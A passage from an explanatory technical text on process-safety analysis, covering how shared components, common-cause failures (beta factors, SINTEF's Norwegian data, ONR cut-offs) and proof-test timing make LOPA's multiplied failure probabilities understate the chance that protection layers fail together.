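Bridges and colleagues observed organisations splitting one trip into two on paper, and cut sets also show the size of the error this causes. Suppose each of the trip's two sensors has a PFD of 0.003, each of its two valves 0.006 and the logic solver 0.0005. Each half, made up of one sensor, one valve and the logic solver, then has a PFD of 0.0095. An analyst would round that up to 0.01 and take credit for a combined PFD of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

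Treated as one system, the trip fails if the logic solver fails, if both sensors fail or if both valves fail:

0.0005 + 0.003 × 0.003 + 0.006 × 0.006 = 0.000545.

This is more than five times what the analyst claimed, even after rounding up. The logic solver accounts for over 90% of it, and the split reduced the logic solver's contribution to 0.0005 squared.

The split also counts failures that can't happen. It treats a failure of the first sensor and the second valve as defeating both halves, although the second sensor would still detect the hazard and the logic solver would still close the first valve. Counting these failures offsets a little of the error, but the shared causes that the split ignores could add far more. If both valves stuck for the same reason on one demand in 1,000, the true figure would be about 0.0015, or 15 times the claimed figure.

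### Partial credit in practice

Engineers who publish on shared components often worry about the opposite error, in which LOPA gives no credit for them and the company buys equipment it does not need. *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis*, a 2023 conference paper, works through the batch filling of a spherical butane storage tank. Two level transmitters serve the filling controls, an operator alarm, and the trip. LOPA would give the shared components no credit, whereas a fault tree gives them appropriate credit. A 2024 CEP Magazine article with the same title presents the case to a wider readership and recommends following LOPA with a fault tree when the LOPA result looks unreasonable.

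Some illustrative figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a valve sticks open and the sphere keeps filling. The alarm and operator have a PFD of 0.1, the trip has a PFD of 0.01, and each figure includes a probability of 0.0005 that both transmitters have failed. The fault tree gives

0.0005 + 0.0995 × 0.0095 = 0.00145.

LOPA with credit for only the trip gives 0.01, about seven times too high. Multiplying the two PFDs gives 0.001, less than a third too low. The shared transmitters cause little error here because both have to fail and because the operator's PFD of 0.1 makes the product fairly large.

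*Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) uses fault trees for layers that are "almost" independent. The layers may share parts of an instrument loop or utilities such as electricity, cooling water or the compressed air that moves the valves. They may also stand close enough together that one fire could destroy both. All of these shared causes can go into the tree as basic events under two or more layers, but the analyst has to consider what each one does. Designers often arrange valves so that losing air moves them to the safe position, and in that case a lost air supply shuts the plant down and does not belong in the tree. The paper also compares LOPA's powers of ten with best-estimate data for the components. Someone who changes from LOPA to a fault tree usually changes the input values as well, so the difference between the two results isn't all due to sharing.

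*Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* (2018) uses a LOPA of a batch reactor to find the shared instruments. It then models the control loop and the trip as a single "meta-function", adds beta factors for common-cause failures, and compares test intervals that would meet the target at low maintenance cost.

A different kind of sharing occurs when one trip protects against several initiating events. Marszal (2023), in *Expanding from LOPA to quantitative bow tie analysis*, objects that LOPA covers one cause and one consequence at a time, so a company can under-design a safeguard that protects against several causes. If each of five causes bursts the same vessel 0.000004 times a year, every worksheet meets a target of 0.00001 per year, but the vessel bursts 0.00002 times a year. This error comes from not adding the frequencies and would occur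 even if all the layers were independent. Marszal's remedy is the bow tie, a diagram with the causes on the left, the loss of containment in the middle and the possible consequences on the right. It can also include safeguards that only make an accident smaller, such as a system that isolates a leak, because the reduced consequence gets its own branch.

### When sharing beats separate equipment

Stack (2009) goes further in *Evaluating non‐independent protection layers*, using fault tree examples to argue that a control system and a safety system with shared inputs and outputs can outperform systems with dedicated ones. The reason is easiest to see with a valve.

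Take a plant where the trip closes its own shut-off valve, with a PFD of 0.01. There are 0.1 demands a year, and a stuck control valve causes 0.03 of them. With the shut-off valve alone, 0.001 demands a year get through. Now let the trip close the control valve as well, by cutting off its air supply. This does nothing for the 0.03 demands in which the control valve is stuck. On the other 0.07, both valves have to fail, and if the control valve also has a PFD of 0.01, the total falls to

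0.03 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0003 per year.

The plant is about three times safer with no additional valve, but LOPA's rule would give no credit for the improvement. Boudreaux mentions this option but warns that the added complexity can harm reliability.

Sharing sensors is more of a compromise. Dowell analysed three sensors shared by the controller and the trip. The controller uses the middle reading, and the trip acts if two of the three sensors detect the hazard, so no single sensor failure can cause the accident. Dowell calculated that the three sensors have a PFD of 0.00056 in the trip and fail about 0.0011 times a year in the control loop, compared with 0.0167 times a year for one sensor.

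The table uses those figures for a rough comparison with separate sensors. It assumes that tests are yearly, which gives a single trip sensor a PFD of about 0.008, and that causes other than sensors produce 0.2 demands a year. It includes only accidents in which the trip's sensors fail to detect the hazard.

| Arrangement | After a control sensor failure, per year | After other demands, per year | Total |
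|---|---|---|---|
| One control sensor, one trip sensor | 0.00014 | 0.0017 | 0.0018 |
| Three shared sensors | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |
| One control sensor, three trip sensors | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Three shared sensors are better than two separate ones here because most demands start outside the sensors, and the shared arrangement makes the trip much more reliable for those demands. If they occurred less than about once every eight years, two separate sensors would be better. Adding a fourth sensor is better than either arrangement by a factor of ten or more, provided it really is independent of the other three. The case for sharing sensors therefore depends on what the company would otherwise install.

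Dowell sets strict conditions for the result, including that the plant repairs every detected failure within 72 hours. If two of the three sensors are out of service, control and protection both depend on the last one, as they did on the refinery heater's transmitter. Kenexis advises against sharing field equipment ("Please don't"), partly because it has found that separate hardware costs less than the analysis needed to justify sharing. Boudreaux agrees that the analysis can cost more than it saves but notes that a company can often reuse it.

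### Sharing that the analyst has not drawn

A fault tree includes only the connections that an analyst enters, and the software makes them easy to miss. In the current program from Kenexis (2026), an analyst who copies a transmitter from one trip to another must choose between pasting a reference to the same transmitter and creating a new instance, which is an independent component. Creating a new instance by mistake changes the joint failure probability in the vessel example from 0.00206 back to 0.0001, although the diagram would look almost the same. The program also accepts "undeveloped" events as placeholders with a failure probability of zero, so a shared power supply that the analyst meant to fill in later would contribute nothing to the result.

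Even a correctly drawn tree relies on multiplication. In the vessel example, the term for A and B, 0.008 × 0.008, assumes that the parts that the two trips do not share fail independently. This assumption is more plausible for components than for whole layers, but it can still be wrong, for instance if one technician adjusts both valves.

Dowell's figures suggest how much a cause left out of the tree can matter. At the failure rates in that analysis, independent faults would disable two of the three sensors on only a few demands in a million. The calculated PFD is 0.00056, so nearly all of it must come from the one shared cause in the model, human error when calibrating the sensors. Without calibration error in the tree, the PFD would have been about a hundred times lower. Bridges and colleagues similarly object that standard calculations for automatic trips include instrument failures but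 leave out miscalibration of several sensors and trips that someone has left switched off. They think a trip that looks like SIL 3, with a PFD below 0.001, can perform like SIL 1, with a PFD above 0.01, because of these omissions.

In *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, Lundteigen and Rausand recommend looking for shared causes after solving the fault tree. The analyst checks what the components in each minimal cut set have in common. For example, a temperature transmitter and a pressure transmitter may be far apart in the diagram but next to each other in the plant, where the same vibration can damage both. The analyst is more likely to notice this once the two appear in one cut set, and can then add a common-cause term using a beta factor.

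An ordinary fault tree also doesn't represent the order or timing of failures. Dowell planned to use one for the three sensors but found it hard to represent failures that happen in sequence, some repaired within days and others hidden until the next test. Dowell therefore used a Markov model, which tracks the system's state as parts fail and crews repair them. Tolo and Andrews use such models only for the components that need them. In their example, one component takes over the load of two others when they fail, and the extra load makes it more likely to fail. The analyst models those three together, calculates the probability of each combination of working and failed components, and uses these results in the fault tree in place of the separate probabilities.

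## Common-cause failures and the beta-factor floor

Nobody can list every shared cause that belongs in a fault tree, so engineers usually cover the unlisted ones with a single number.

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more components or layers fail within a short time. The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also makes its partners fail. Nuclear engineers introduced it in 1974 (Govardhan Rao, *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, 2026). The beta factor is now the most widely used way to calculate common-cause failures, mainly because it adds only one number.

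### From failure rate to joint probability

Take two identical devices that each fail at a rate λ. The model splits this rate into βλ, for failures that disable both devices at once, and (1 − β)λ, for failures that disable only one. A device's PFD is proportional to its failure rate, so the PFD, p, splits in the same proportions. Both devices are down if a shared cause has struck, which has probability βp, or if each has failed by itself, which has probability (1 − β)p × (1 − β)p. Together these give

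joint failure probability ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p².

Dividing by the product, p², gives

understatement factor ≈ β/p + (1 − β)²,

which is about 1 + β/p when β is small. Guidance from an industry group, The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, has the same two terms, with an adjustment for the timing of proof tests.

The formula is the same as for a shared transmitter, with βp in place of the transmitter's failure probability. If each of the vessel's two automatic trips has its own transmitter and a PFD of 0.01, the understatement factor is about 3 at a β of 2% and 11 at a β of 10%. The vessel misses its tolerable frequency once β exceeds about 9%, the same threshold as for the correlation. β is harder to estimate than a transmitter's failure rate, which an analyst can look up, because it covers causes that nobody has identified.

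### A floor under any number of layers

If one cause can disable every layer, adding layers does nothing about that cause. For n identical layers,

joint failure probability ≈ βp + (1 − β)ⁿpⁿ,

and βp stays the same however large n becomes. Three layers with PFDs of 0.01 have a product of 0.000001. With a β of 10% their joint failure probability is 0.001, so the product is too low by a factor of 1,000. A company that added the third layer to an existing pair would record a hundredfold improvement, but the joint failure probability would fall by only 7%.

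The floor is somewhat too high because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every device. In practice, it may disable only two of four. IGEM, the British gas engineers' institution, says the basic model applies to a simple pair of redundant items.

Norwegian oil companies and their suppliers use an extension called the PDS method, which the research institute SINTEF developed with them. In this method, β is defined for a pair of devices as the probability that the second is down from the same cause, given that the first has failed. For larger groups, the analyst multiplies βp by a configuration factor. *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, lists this factor as 1.0 for two devices, 0.5 for three, 0.3 for four and 0.15 for six, when any one working device is enough. A factor of 0.5 means that when a shared cause disables two particular devices, it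 also disables the third half the time.

| Layers, each with PFD 0.01 | Product | Basic model, β = 10% | With the PDS factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.000000000001 | 0.0010 | 0.00015 |

With the PDS factor, going from two layers to six reduces the joint failure probability about sevenfold, whereas multiplying the layers' individual failure probabilities gives a hundred-million-fold reduction.

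The factor can also exceed 1. A trip that acts only when two of its three sensors detect the hazard fails if any two sensors fail. There are three such pairs, so the starting value is 3. This triple-counts the case where all three sensors fail, and subtracting the two extra counts, 0.5 each, leaves 2.0. Shared causes therefore contribute twice as much to this arrangement's PFD as to that of a two-sensor trip where either sensor is enough.

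### What Norwegian maintenance records showed

For a long time, oil companies took their β values mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants. SINTEF set out to measure β in the oil and gas industry itself and reported the results in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015). The researchers reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, the reports that crews file when equipment needs attention, from six Norwegian installations. Most reviews covered three or four years.

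The researchers spent three to five days with each site's automation, mechanical and process staff, reviewing the notifications one by one. They first identified the dangerous hidden failures, in which a device could not do its safety job and nothing revealed this until a test or a real demand. They counted these as common-cause failures if they affected devices in the same equipment group, had the same root cause, and were found by staff in the same round of testing or at about the same time in operation. Many notifications gave no cause, so the team asked the site's staff or inferred a shared cause when several similar devices had failed in the same way.

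| Equipment | Dangerous hidden failures | Of these, in common-cause events | β assumed before | β proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Relief valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

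The proposed values are lower than the plain share of failures in common-cause events because that share exaggerates β when one event disables many devices. Of the 54 hidden failures in level transmitters, 41 happened singly and 13 belonged to three common-cause events, with nine, two and two failures. The plain share is 13/54, or 24%. Counting every event as a pair of failures gives 6/47, or 13%. The researchers gave most weight to a third estimate, the chance that when one device failed, another given device in the same group had failed too. The records did not include group sizes, so the researchers assumed that every group was as large as the largest event, which gives groups of nine and a β of 18% for level transmitters.

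They then adjusted the results by judgement, mostly downwards. For fire dampers, they proposed 20%, although the three estimates ranged from 36% to 52%. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but they are clearly higher than the 5% to 7% assumed previously, since the lowest estimate for any equipment by any method was 10%.

Some of the counting rules could have made β too high. The team counted two valves that failed together even if they served different parts of the plant and neither backed up the other. Other rules could have made β too low by excluding failures that shared a cause but appeared in different test intervals. They also excluded single failures whose cause could easily have affected other devices, such as when a crew adjusted one valve wrongly.

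The bigger uncertainty is that the study contains only 56 common-cause events, and a few of them account for a large share of the failures. Poorly designed hydraulic connections made 19 shutdown valves close too slowly. Eleven more valves were designed to open on failure but were installed where valves needed to close. Twelve of the 23 fire damper failures came from six dampers on one air inlet, which failed to close in a test and failed again two years later. The cause was unclear the first time, and nobody investigated it further the second time.

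Estimates of β for shutdown valves also varied by site, from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. With PFDs of 0.01, multiplying would understate the joint failure probability by a factor of about 6 at the first site and 40 at the second, although their LOPA worksheets would be identical.

The 2021 edition of the PDS data handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated its recommended values of β based on this study. It recommends 8% for shutdown valves on the platform itself, which is above the old 5% but a third below the 12% that the study proposed. If valves caused nearly all the failures of the vessel's two trips, the vessel would meet its target with a β of 8% but miss it with 12%.

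The trip that some organisations counted as two had a PFD of 0.000545 without common-cause failures. The older values of β, 6% for the sensors and 5% for the valves, raise this to about 0.0010, and the study's values of 15% and 12% raise it to 0.0017.

An analyst who combines β with a fault tree must avoid counting a cause twice. In one case that Hauge and colleagues describe, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire because air had entered the hydraulic unit that powered them all. They say an analyst should ideally model such a unit as a separate component. However, ten of the 17 common-cause failures of blowdown valves came from low pressure in the air supply, which is also a shared utility. If the fault tree already includes the air supply, using a β of 12% for these valves counts some air-supply failures twice.

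### Choosing β for one plant

Few plants have enough failures to measure their own β, so analysts usually estimate it by scoring the plant's defences against shared causes. The best-known method is in part 6 of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems that IEC 61511 adapts to the process industry. The analyst answers about 40 yes-or-no questions on eight subjects, including the devices' physical separation, differences in technology, staff training and environmental control. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 0.5% to 5% for logic solvers or 1% to 10% for sensors and valves.

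Hauge and colleagues think the upper limit of 10% may be too low for some sites and several kinds of equipment. They also object that β responds too little to improvements. A company usually has to improve its score on several questions before β drops to the next value in the table, so moving two devices further apart may not change β.

Govardhan Rao argues nearly the opposite, that the checklist often produces values that are too high, which leads companies to add safety features they do not need. That thesis concerns railways, so the measured values are better evidence for oil and gas equipment. Both sources describe the checklist as too general. Govardhan Rao found that operational factors caused most common-cause failures in railway records, whereas the checklist concentrates on design. In the Norwegian data, design accounted for an estimated 45% of the problem for shutdown valves but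 only 25% for pressure transmitters, where operation and maintenance accounted for 40%.

SINTEF therefore wrote separate checklists for several kinds of equipment. Each question covers one cause and has a weight that reflects how often the researchers had seen it. The weights add up to 100%. The analyst multiplies each weight by 3 if the plant has no defence against the cause, by 1 for an average defence, by 0.5 for a better one, and by 0.1 if the plant has documented that its defence works very well. The analyst then adds the results and multiplies the general value of β by the sum. For shutdown valves, β can range from 1.2% to 36%.

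In SINTEF's example for these valves, good defences reduce the design part from 45% to 33% and the environmental part from 20% to 13%. If operation and maintenance are average, that part stays at 35%, so the total is 81% and β falls from 12% to about 10%. Documented evidence matters because a defence that the company merely believes in can at best halve a question's weight.

Plant experience is only a weak check on the estimate of β. Hauge and colleagues suggest weighting the β assumed in the design against what staff observe. If the design value was 10% and ten years passed without a common-cause failure, their approach would lower β somewhat, but not to zero.

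### Layers of different kinds

LOPA usually multiplies the PFDs of different kinds of layers, such as an operator, an automatic trip and a relief valve, rather than those of identical devices. The beta-factor model is most open to criticism when applied to such different layers. The SINTEF team searched for shared causes only within an equipment group, so it could not have measured how often one cause disables both a transmitter and a relief valve. An analyst who applies a β of 10% to that pair is using a number estimated from pairs of transmitters or pairs of valves. Engineers use diverse equipment largely to avoid the faults that identical devices share, so the true value should usually be lower, but nobody has comparable data to show by how much.

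Unequal PFDs add a further difficulty. β is a fraction of a component's failures, and a shared cause that disables both layers on one demand in 1,000 is 10% of the failures of a trip with a PFD of 0.01 but only 1% of those of an operator with a PFD of 0.1. There is no single β for the pair. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, the PDS method handbook, treat non-identical components in an appendix on generalised models. Analysts commonly apply β either to the smaller PFD or to the geometric mean of the two. For this operator and trip, a β of 10% gives:

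| β applied to | Probability of a shared failure | Both fail | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller PFD | 0.001 | 0.0019 | 1.9 |
| Geometric mean | 0.0032 | 0.0038 | 3.8 |
| Larger PFD | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |

Using the larger PFD would mean that the trip never fails unless the operator fails too, and any β above 10% would give an impossible result. The geometric mean has the same problem when the PFDs are further apart. With PFDs of 0.1 and 0.001, a β of 10% already accounts for every failure of the better layer. The smaller PFD always gives a possible answer, but it can be too low if the shared cause causes most of the better layer's failures.

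The usual reply to the criticism is that different kinds of equipment do share causes. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) distinguishes dependence through shared services such as electricity, a shared location, a shared working principle, and human error. Only a shared working principle requires the devices to be alike. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), gives the example of a power station where poor inspection and maintenance let corrosion spread through many safety systems, some so badly corroded that people debated whether they would still work. Diversity can even create errors because, as Hauge and colleagues point out, technicians who look after many types of device become less familiar with each.

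The product of two PFDs of 0.01 is accurate to within 10% only if β is below about 0.1%. An analyst who multiplies the PFDs is therefore also making a judgement about β, and a much more optimistic one than choosing 2% or 5%. Even the best possible score on the IEC checklist gives a β of 1% for sensors and valves.

This does not justify any particular β for a trip and a relief valve, but the analyst can try a range. In the original vessel, β values from 1% to 5% give between 0.000002 and 0.000006 bursts per year, so the design passes at any β in that range. But the company should not treat the tenfold margin in its worksheet as real. If the design passed at some plausible values of β and failed at others, the company would need to look for the specific causes the two layers share.

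### Limits on what a redundant system may claim

Nuclear regulators also deal with causes that nobody can quantify by capping the reliability an operator may claim. ONR's guide calls this cap the common-cause cut-off and defines it as the maximum reliability an operator can claim for a single system "regardless of its diversity or redundancy". It is typically a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.00001. The guide gives the units as both per year and per demand, but only a probability per demand makes sense for a system that acts only when needed. ONR accepts a figure below 0.00001 only in exceptional cases and with very strong justification.

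Multiplying the PFDs of three identical trips, each 0.01, gives 0.000001, ten times lower than even the most generous cut-off of 0.00001. The strictest typical cut-off, 0.001, equals the floor for these trips at a β of 10%. The 0.00001 cut-off would require a β of 0.1%, far below anything SINTEF measured. An operator could defend that cut-off more easily with better devices, because PFDs of 0.0001 and a β of 10% would put the floor at 0.00001.

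If an operator needs more reliability than the cut-off allows, ONR expects it to consider more than one diverse system. For faults that occur more often than once in 1,000 years, ONR generally requires at least two. Under ONR's 2014 *Safety Assessment Principles*, operators should also address common-cause failure explicitly wherever they rely on redundant or diverse components for high reliability. A new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), has gone out for consultation.

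A cut-off for each system does not establish that the systems are independent of each other. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems at 0.0001 each gives 0.00000001, but a shared cause can invalidate that figure just as it can for two LOPA layers. ONR therefore expects the operator to show that common-cause failures cannot stop the diverse system from working. This includes checking, where practicable, that the two systems do not contain parts from the same sub-supplier, which ONR admits can be hard with interlinked global supply chains. Its main cautionary example is the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which a single event disrupted all the safety systems, regardless of how diverse or well separated they were.

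## Proof-test timing and the product of average probabilities

Two layers that share no component or cause of failure can still fail together more often than the product of their PFDs predicts. This happens when a maintenance crew tests both layers on the same day. A PFD is an average over the test interval, and the product of two averages generally differs from the average of a product.

### Two trips with the same test day

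Take the vessel with two automatic trips again, and suppose that they have separate transmitters and no common-cause failures. Each trip fails 0.02 times a year and has a yearly proof test. The probability that a trip has failed unnoticed is about λt, where t is the time since its last test. It climbs from zero to 0.02 and drops back to zero at the next test, so a graph over several years looks like the teeth of a saw. The average is half the peak:

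PFDavg = λT/2 = 0.01.

On any particular day the two trips are independent, and the probability that both have failed is λt × λt. Averaging this over the whole interval gives

joint failure probability = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3.

LOPA averages each layer's failure probability before multiplying, which gives (λT/2)² = (λT)²/4. The average of the product is (λT)²/3, so LOPA understates it by a factor of 4/3. For these trips, the average joint failure probability is 0.000133 instead of 0.0001, and on the day before the test the joint probability is 0.0004.

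The chain rule gives the same answer. If the first trip has failed, the last test was probably a long time ago. On average, two-thirds of the test interval has passed instead of half, which raises the second trip's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.0133.

The factor does not depend on λ or T, and it is still 4/3 if the two trips have different failure rates. The error from a shared cause, by contrast, grows as the layers become more reliable. In *ISO/TR 12489*, a technical report on reliability calculations for safety systems, project leader Signoret (2014) makes the same comparison for two safety systems that act one after the other, and calculates that LOPA's product is 25% below the true frequency.

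The derivation assumes a constant failure rate, quick repairs and a λT well below 1. It also applies only to layers whose failures stay hidden until a test. This excludes the operator, whose chance of missing an alarm does not start at zero after each test and rise until the next. In the original vessel, the timing error therefore affects mainly the trip and the relief valve. If the crew tests both on the same day, the expected burst frequency is about 0.0000013 per year, and the margin in the worksheet shrinks from a factor of 10 to 7.5.

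### More layers, and the order in which they fail

In *Probability and frequency calculations related to protection layers revisited*, Folleau, Signoret and colleagues (2014) test several common calculations against fault trees of very simple systems and propose replacements. In one case, several protection layers must respond when the control system fails. They question the usual assumption that the layers and the control system are independent, and take the order of the failures into account.

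The order of failures matters because an accident can happen only if the control loop fails last. If any layer still works when the loop fails, that layer stops the pressure rise. This ordering also gives a quick way to find the timing error for any number of layers.

Suppose the control loop and n layers all fail between the same two tests, each at a random moment. The control loop is equally likely to be in any position among the n + 1 failures, so the probability that it comes last is 1/(n + 1). LOPA in effect uses 1/2 for each layer, because each has an even chance of failing before the control loop, and multiplies the halves to get 1/2ⁿ. But if the control loop fails late in the interval, it probably fails after all of the layers, so these chances are not independent. Dividing the correct probability by LOPA's gives

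understatement factor = 2ⁿ/(n + 1).

This is 4/3 for two layers and 2 for three. The 61508 Association reaches the same formula by integration, since the average of (λt)ⁿ over the interval is (λT)ⁿ/(n + 1).

### Tests on different days

A crew can reverse the error by testing the layers at different times. Suppose it tests the second trip half an interval after the first. When one trip has gone t since its test, the other has gone t + T/2. This pattern repeats every half interval, so the average only has to cover that time:

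(2/T) ∫₀^(T/2) λt × λ(t + T/2) dt = 5(λT)²/24.

LOPA's product is 6(λT)²/24, so the understatement factor is 5/6 and the product is too high. The dependence is mildly negative because when one trip is most likely to have failed, the other is only halfway between tests.

The same calculation works for any gap between the test days. If the gap is a fraction a of the interval,

understatement factor = 4/3 − 2a(1 − a).

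With yearly tests, the product is exact when the gap is about 11 weeks. The factor averages 1 over all possible gaps, so an analyst who knows nothing about the schedule has no reason to expect an error in either direction. But once a plant has fixed its test days, the error stays the same every year.

The table compares same-day tests with evenly spaced ones, using the 61508 Association's formulas for layers with equal PFDs.

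| Layers | Factor, all tests on one day | Factor, tests evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 93 | 0.10 |

The calculation is harder when only some of the devices have to fail, because the result depends on which ones fail and when each was last tested. The Association wrote a program that goes through every subset and averages the results. For a trip that needs two of its three sensors, testing all three on the same day gives a PFD of 4 times the square of one sensor's PFD. Testing them a third of a test interval apart lowers the multiplier to 8/3.

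Layers often have different test intervals as well. Suppose the crew tests the trip every T₁ years and the relief valve every m × T₁ years, and each test of the valve falls on a test day of the trip. Number the trip's intervals from 0 to m − 1, starting from the valve's last test. In interval k, when the trip has gone t since its test, the valve has gone kT₁ + t. The average of t(kT₁ + t) over that interval is

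kT₁²/2 + T₁²/3.

The average of k over all the intervals is (m − 1)/2, so the overall average is T₁²(m/4 + 1/12). The product of the separate averages is T₁/2 × mT₁/2 = mT₁²/4. Dividing the first by the second gives

understatement factor = 1 + 1/(3m).

If the trip is tested every year and the relief valve every four years, the factor is only 1.08. The trip's failure probability rises and falls four times while the valve's rises once, so only one of the trip's four peaks coincides with the valve's.

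### Signoret's numerical case

Signoret considers two independent components that each fail at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and are tested every 1,000 hours. The failure rate times the test interval, λT, is 0.1, so each component has an average failure probability of about 0.05.

| Calculation | Average joint probability | Highest joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the averages | 0.0025 | Not available |
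| Both tests at the same time | 0.00313 | 0.00905 |
| Staggered tests | 0.00192 | 0.0046 |

Signoret prints the product as 0.00225, but 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.0025, the value used in the table. With that value, the correct average for simultaneous tests is 1.25 times the product. This ratio is below 4/3 because λt slightly overstates the failure probability when it is as high as 10%. The exact formula, 1 − e^(−λt), gives an average of 0.0484 for each component, and the product of the two averages is 0.00234. The correct average is then 1.34 times the product for simultaneous tests and 0.82 times the product for staggered tests, close to the 4/3 and 5/6 from the simple derivation.

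Staggering the tests also halves the highest joint probability, but the product of averages cannot show this. Signoret remarks that an average PFD is not a very good indicator for the people who work at a plant. When the layers are tested at the same time, someone standing next to the vessel the day before the tests faces three times the average joint failure probability.

The error is specific to AND gates. When either of these components alone can disable the system, the usual calculation gives 0.0975, slightly above the correct average of 0.0937 for simultaneous tests.

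### Correction factors for redundant layers

The timing error is larger for layers that contain redundant devices. If a layer fails only when k of its devices have failed, its failure probability grows in proportion to tᵏ. It stays low for most of the interval and rises steeply at the end. The average of tᵏ is Tᵏ/(k + 1), so for two layers that need k₁ and k₂ failures and have the same test days,

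understatement factor = (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)/(k₁ + k₂ + 1).

Two single devices again give 4/3. Two redundant pairs give 9/5, so Signoret finds LOPA's product 44% too low in that case. The PDS method uses the same formula as a correction factor. The analyst multiplies the PFDs of the safety systems as usual and multiplies the result by the factor.

Choosing k is difficult because the parts of a trip can have different amounts of redundancy, such as three sensors, one logic solver and two valves. Lundteigen (2016), in *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method*, reports that the method offers six approaches and works through three of them for a pair of such systems. Using the most redundant part of each system gives a factor of 2, and using the least redundant part gives 4/3. Weighting the parts by their contribution to the PFD gives 1.34. Lundteigen considers the first approach unrealistic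 in most cases because it assumes that the most redundant part contributes the most to the PFD.

Common-cause failures are another reason to prefer a value near 4/3. For two valves, each with a PFD of 0.01, and a β of 10%, shared causes account for over 90% of the joint failure probability. The probability of a shared failure grows in proportion to t, as it does for a single device, so the pair behaves almost like one valve with a lower PFD.

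The timing error can also occur in fault trees. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that most fault tree programs use an average probability for each basic event and then multiply these averages within a minimal cut set. They correct this by multiplying the result for each cut set by 2ⁿ/(n + 1), where n is the number of components in the set. In the earlier example of two trips with a shared transmitter, the transmitter alone is a cut set and needs no correction. The other cut set, a separate failure in each trip, has a probability of 0.008 × 0.008, and multiplying this by 4/3 raises the total only from 0.00206 to about 0.00209.

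Signoret recommends calculating the probability of every basic event on one date and solving the tree for that date. The computer repeats this for many dates and averages the results. The analyst then needs no correction factors, can enter any test schedule and can see when the risk peaks.

Annex J of the guidance part of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) addresses this problem for plants with multiple safety systems. It uses the term "systemic dependencies", which Signoret uses for the timing effect. The annex compares conventional calculations with accurate ones and gives corrective coefficients for simultaneous proof tests. It also covers staggered tests and common-cause failures between two systems.

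It also covers shared repair resources. If one crew looks after both systems, a failed device in the second may have to wait until the crew has repaired the first. The devices fail independently, but they are out of service together for longer than separate calculations would give.

IEC refers readers to Annex J when it warns about simplified methods such as LOPA, but an analyst who reads only the LOPA annex could easily miss the corrections.

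### Failures that tests never reveal

The sawtooth falls to zero only if the proof test finds every failure, and real tests often miss some. For example, a technician who applies pressure directly to a transmitter may see a correct response even though the small pipe connecting it to the vessel is plugged. The 61508 Association calls failures that neither automatic checks nor proof tests reveal "residual", and assumes they remain until a more thorough test, a refurbishment or a replacement.

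Suppose the yearly test misses 10% of a trip's failures and the plant replaces its trips every ten years. Failures the test can find happen 0.018 times a year and contribute 0.018 × 1/2 = 0.009 to the PFD. The failures it misses happen 0.002 times a year, but they accumulate for up to ten years and contribute 0.002 × 10/2 = 0.01. The PFD is therefore 0.019, nearly twice the 0.01 an analyst would get by assuming a perfect test.

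If the plant installed both trips at the same time and tests them on the same days, their joint failure probability averages about 0.00043 over the ten years, more than four times the worksheet's 0.0001. Most of the difference comes from using the wrong PFDs, since multiplying the correct ones gives 0.00036. The remaining factor of about 1.2 is the timing error, which now includes the effect of both trips aging together. Just before the replacement, the joint failure probability reaches about 0.0014.

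The PDS method can also represent these failures by adding a fixed probability to the PFD. Lundteigen gives the usual value as 0.0005 per component and describes the measure as more pragmatic than theoretically founded. For a single device with a PFD of 0.01, this adds only 5%. But Lundteigen notes that such failures are often systematic, caused by something like a design mistake rather than wear. Two trips could have the same mistake. If all of these failures affected both trips, the joint failure probability would rise by about 0.0005, which is five times the original product.

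### How the timing error compares with other errors

Iddir (2022), in *LOPA method*, compares three calculations for an overfilled storage tank. In the example, someone misjudges the space left in the tank 0.2 times a year. Three layers can then prevent a spill beyond the site's containment: the normal level control, a separate safety trip and a retention basin.

| Calculation | Level control | Safety trip | Basin | Spills per year |
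|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOPA with standard values | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |
| LOPA with PFDs from fault trees | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.000011 |
| Linked calculation of all layers | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

The last two rows use the same PFDs, yet the linked calculation gives nearly twice as many spills. Test timing probably explains only part of this. The level control is tested every two years and the trip every year, so if the tests coincide, the timing factor is 1 + 1/6, or 1.17. The trip's test is also imperfect, but for single devices like these, imperfect testing could not raise the factor above 4/3. Iddir does not separate the causes of the remaining difference. Replacing the standard PFDs with calculated ones had a much larger effect, a factor of more than five.

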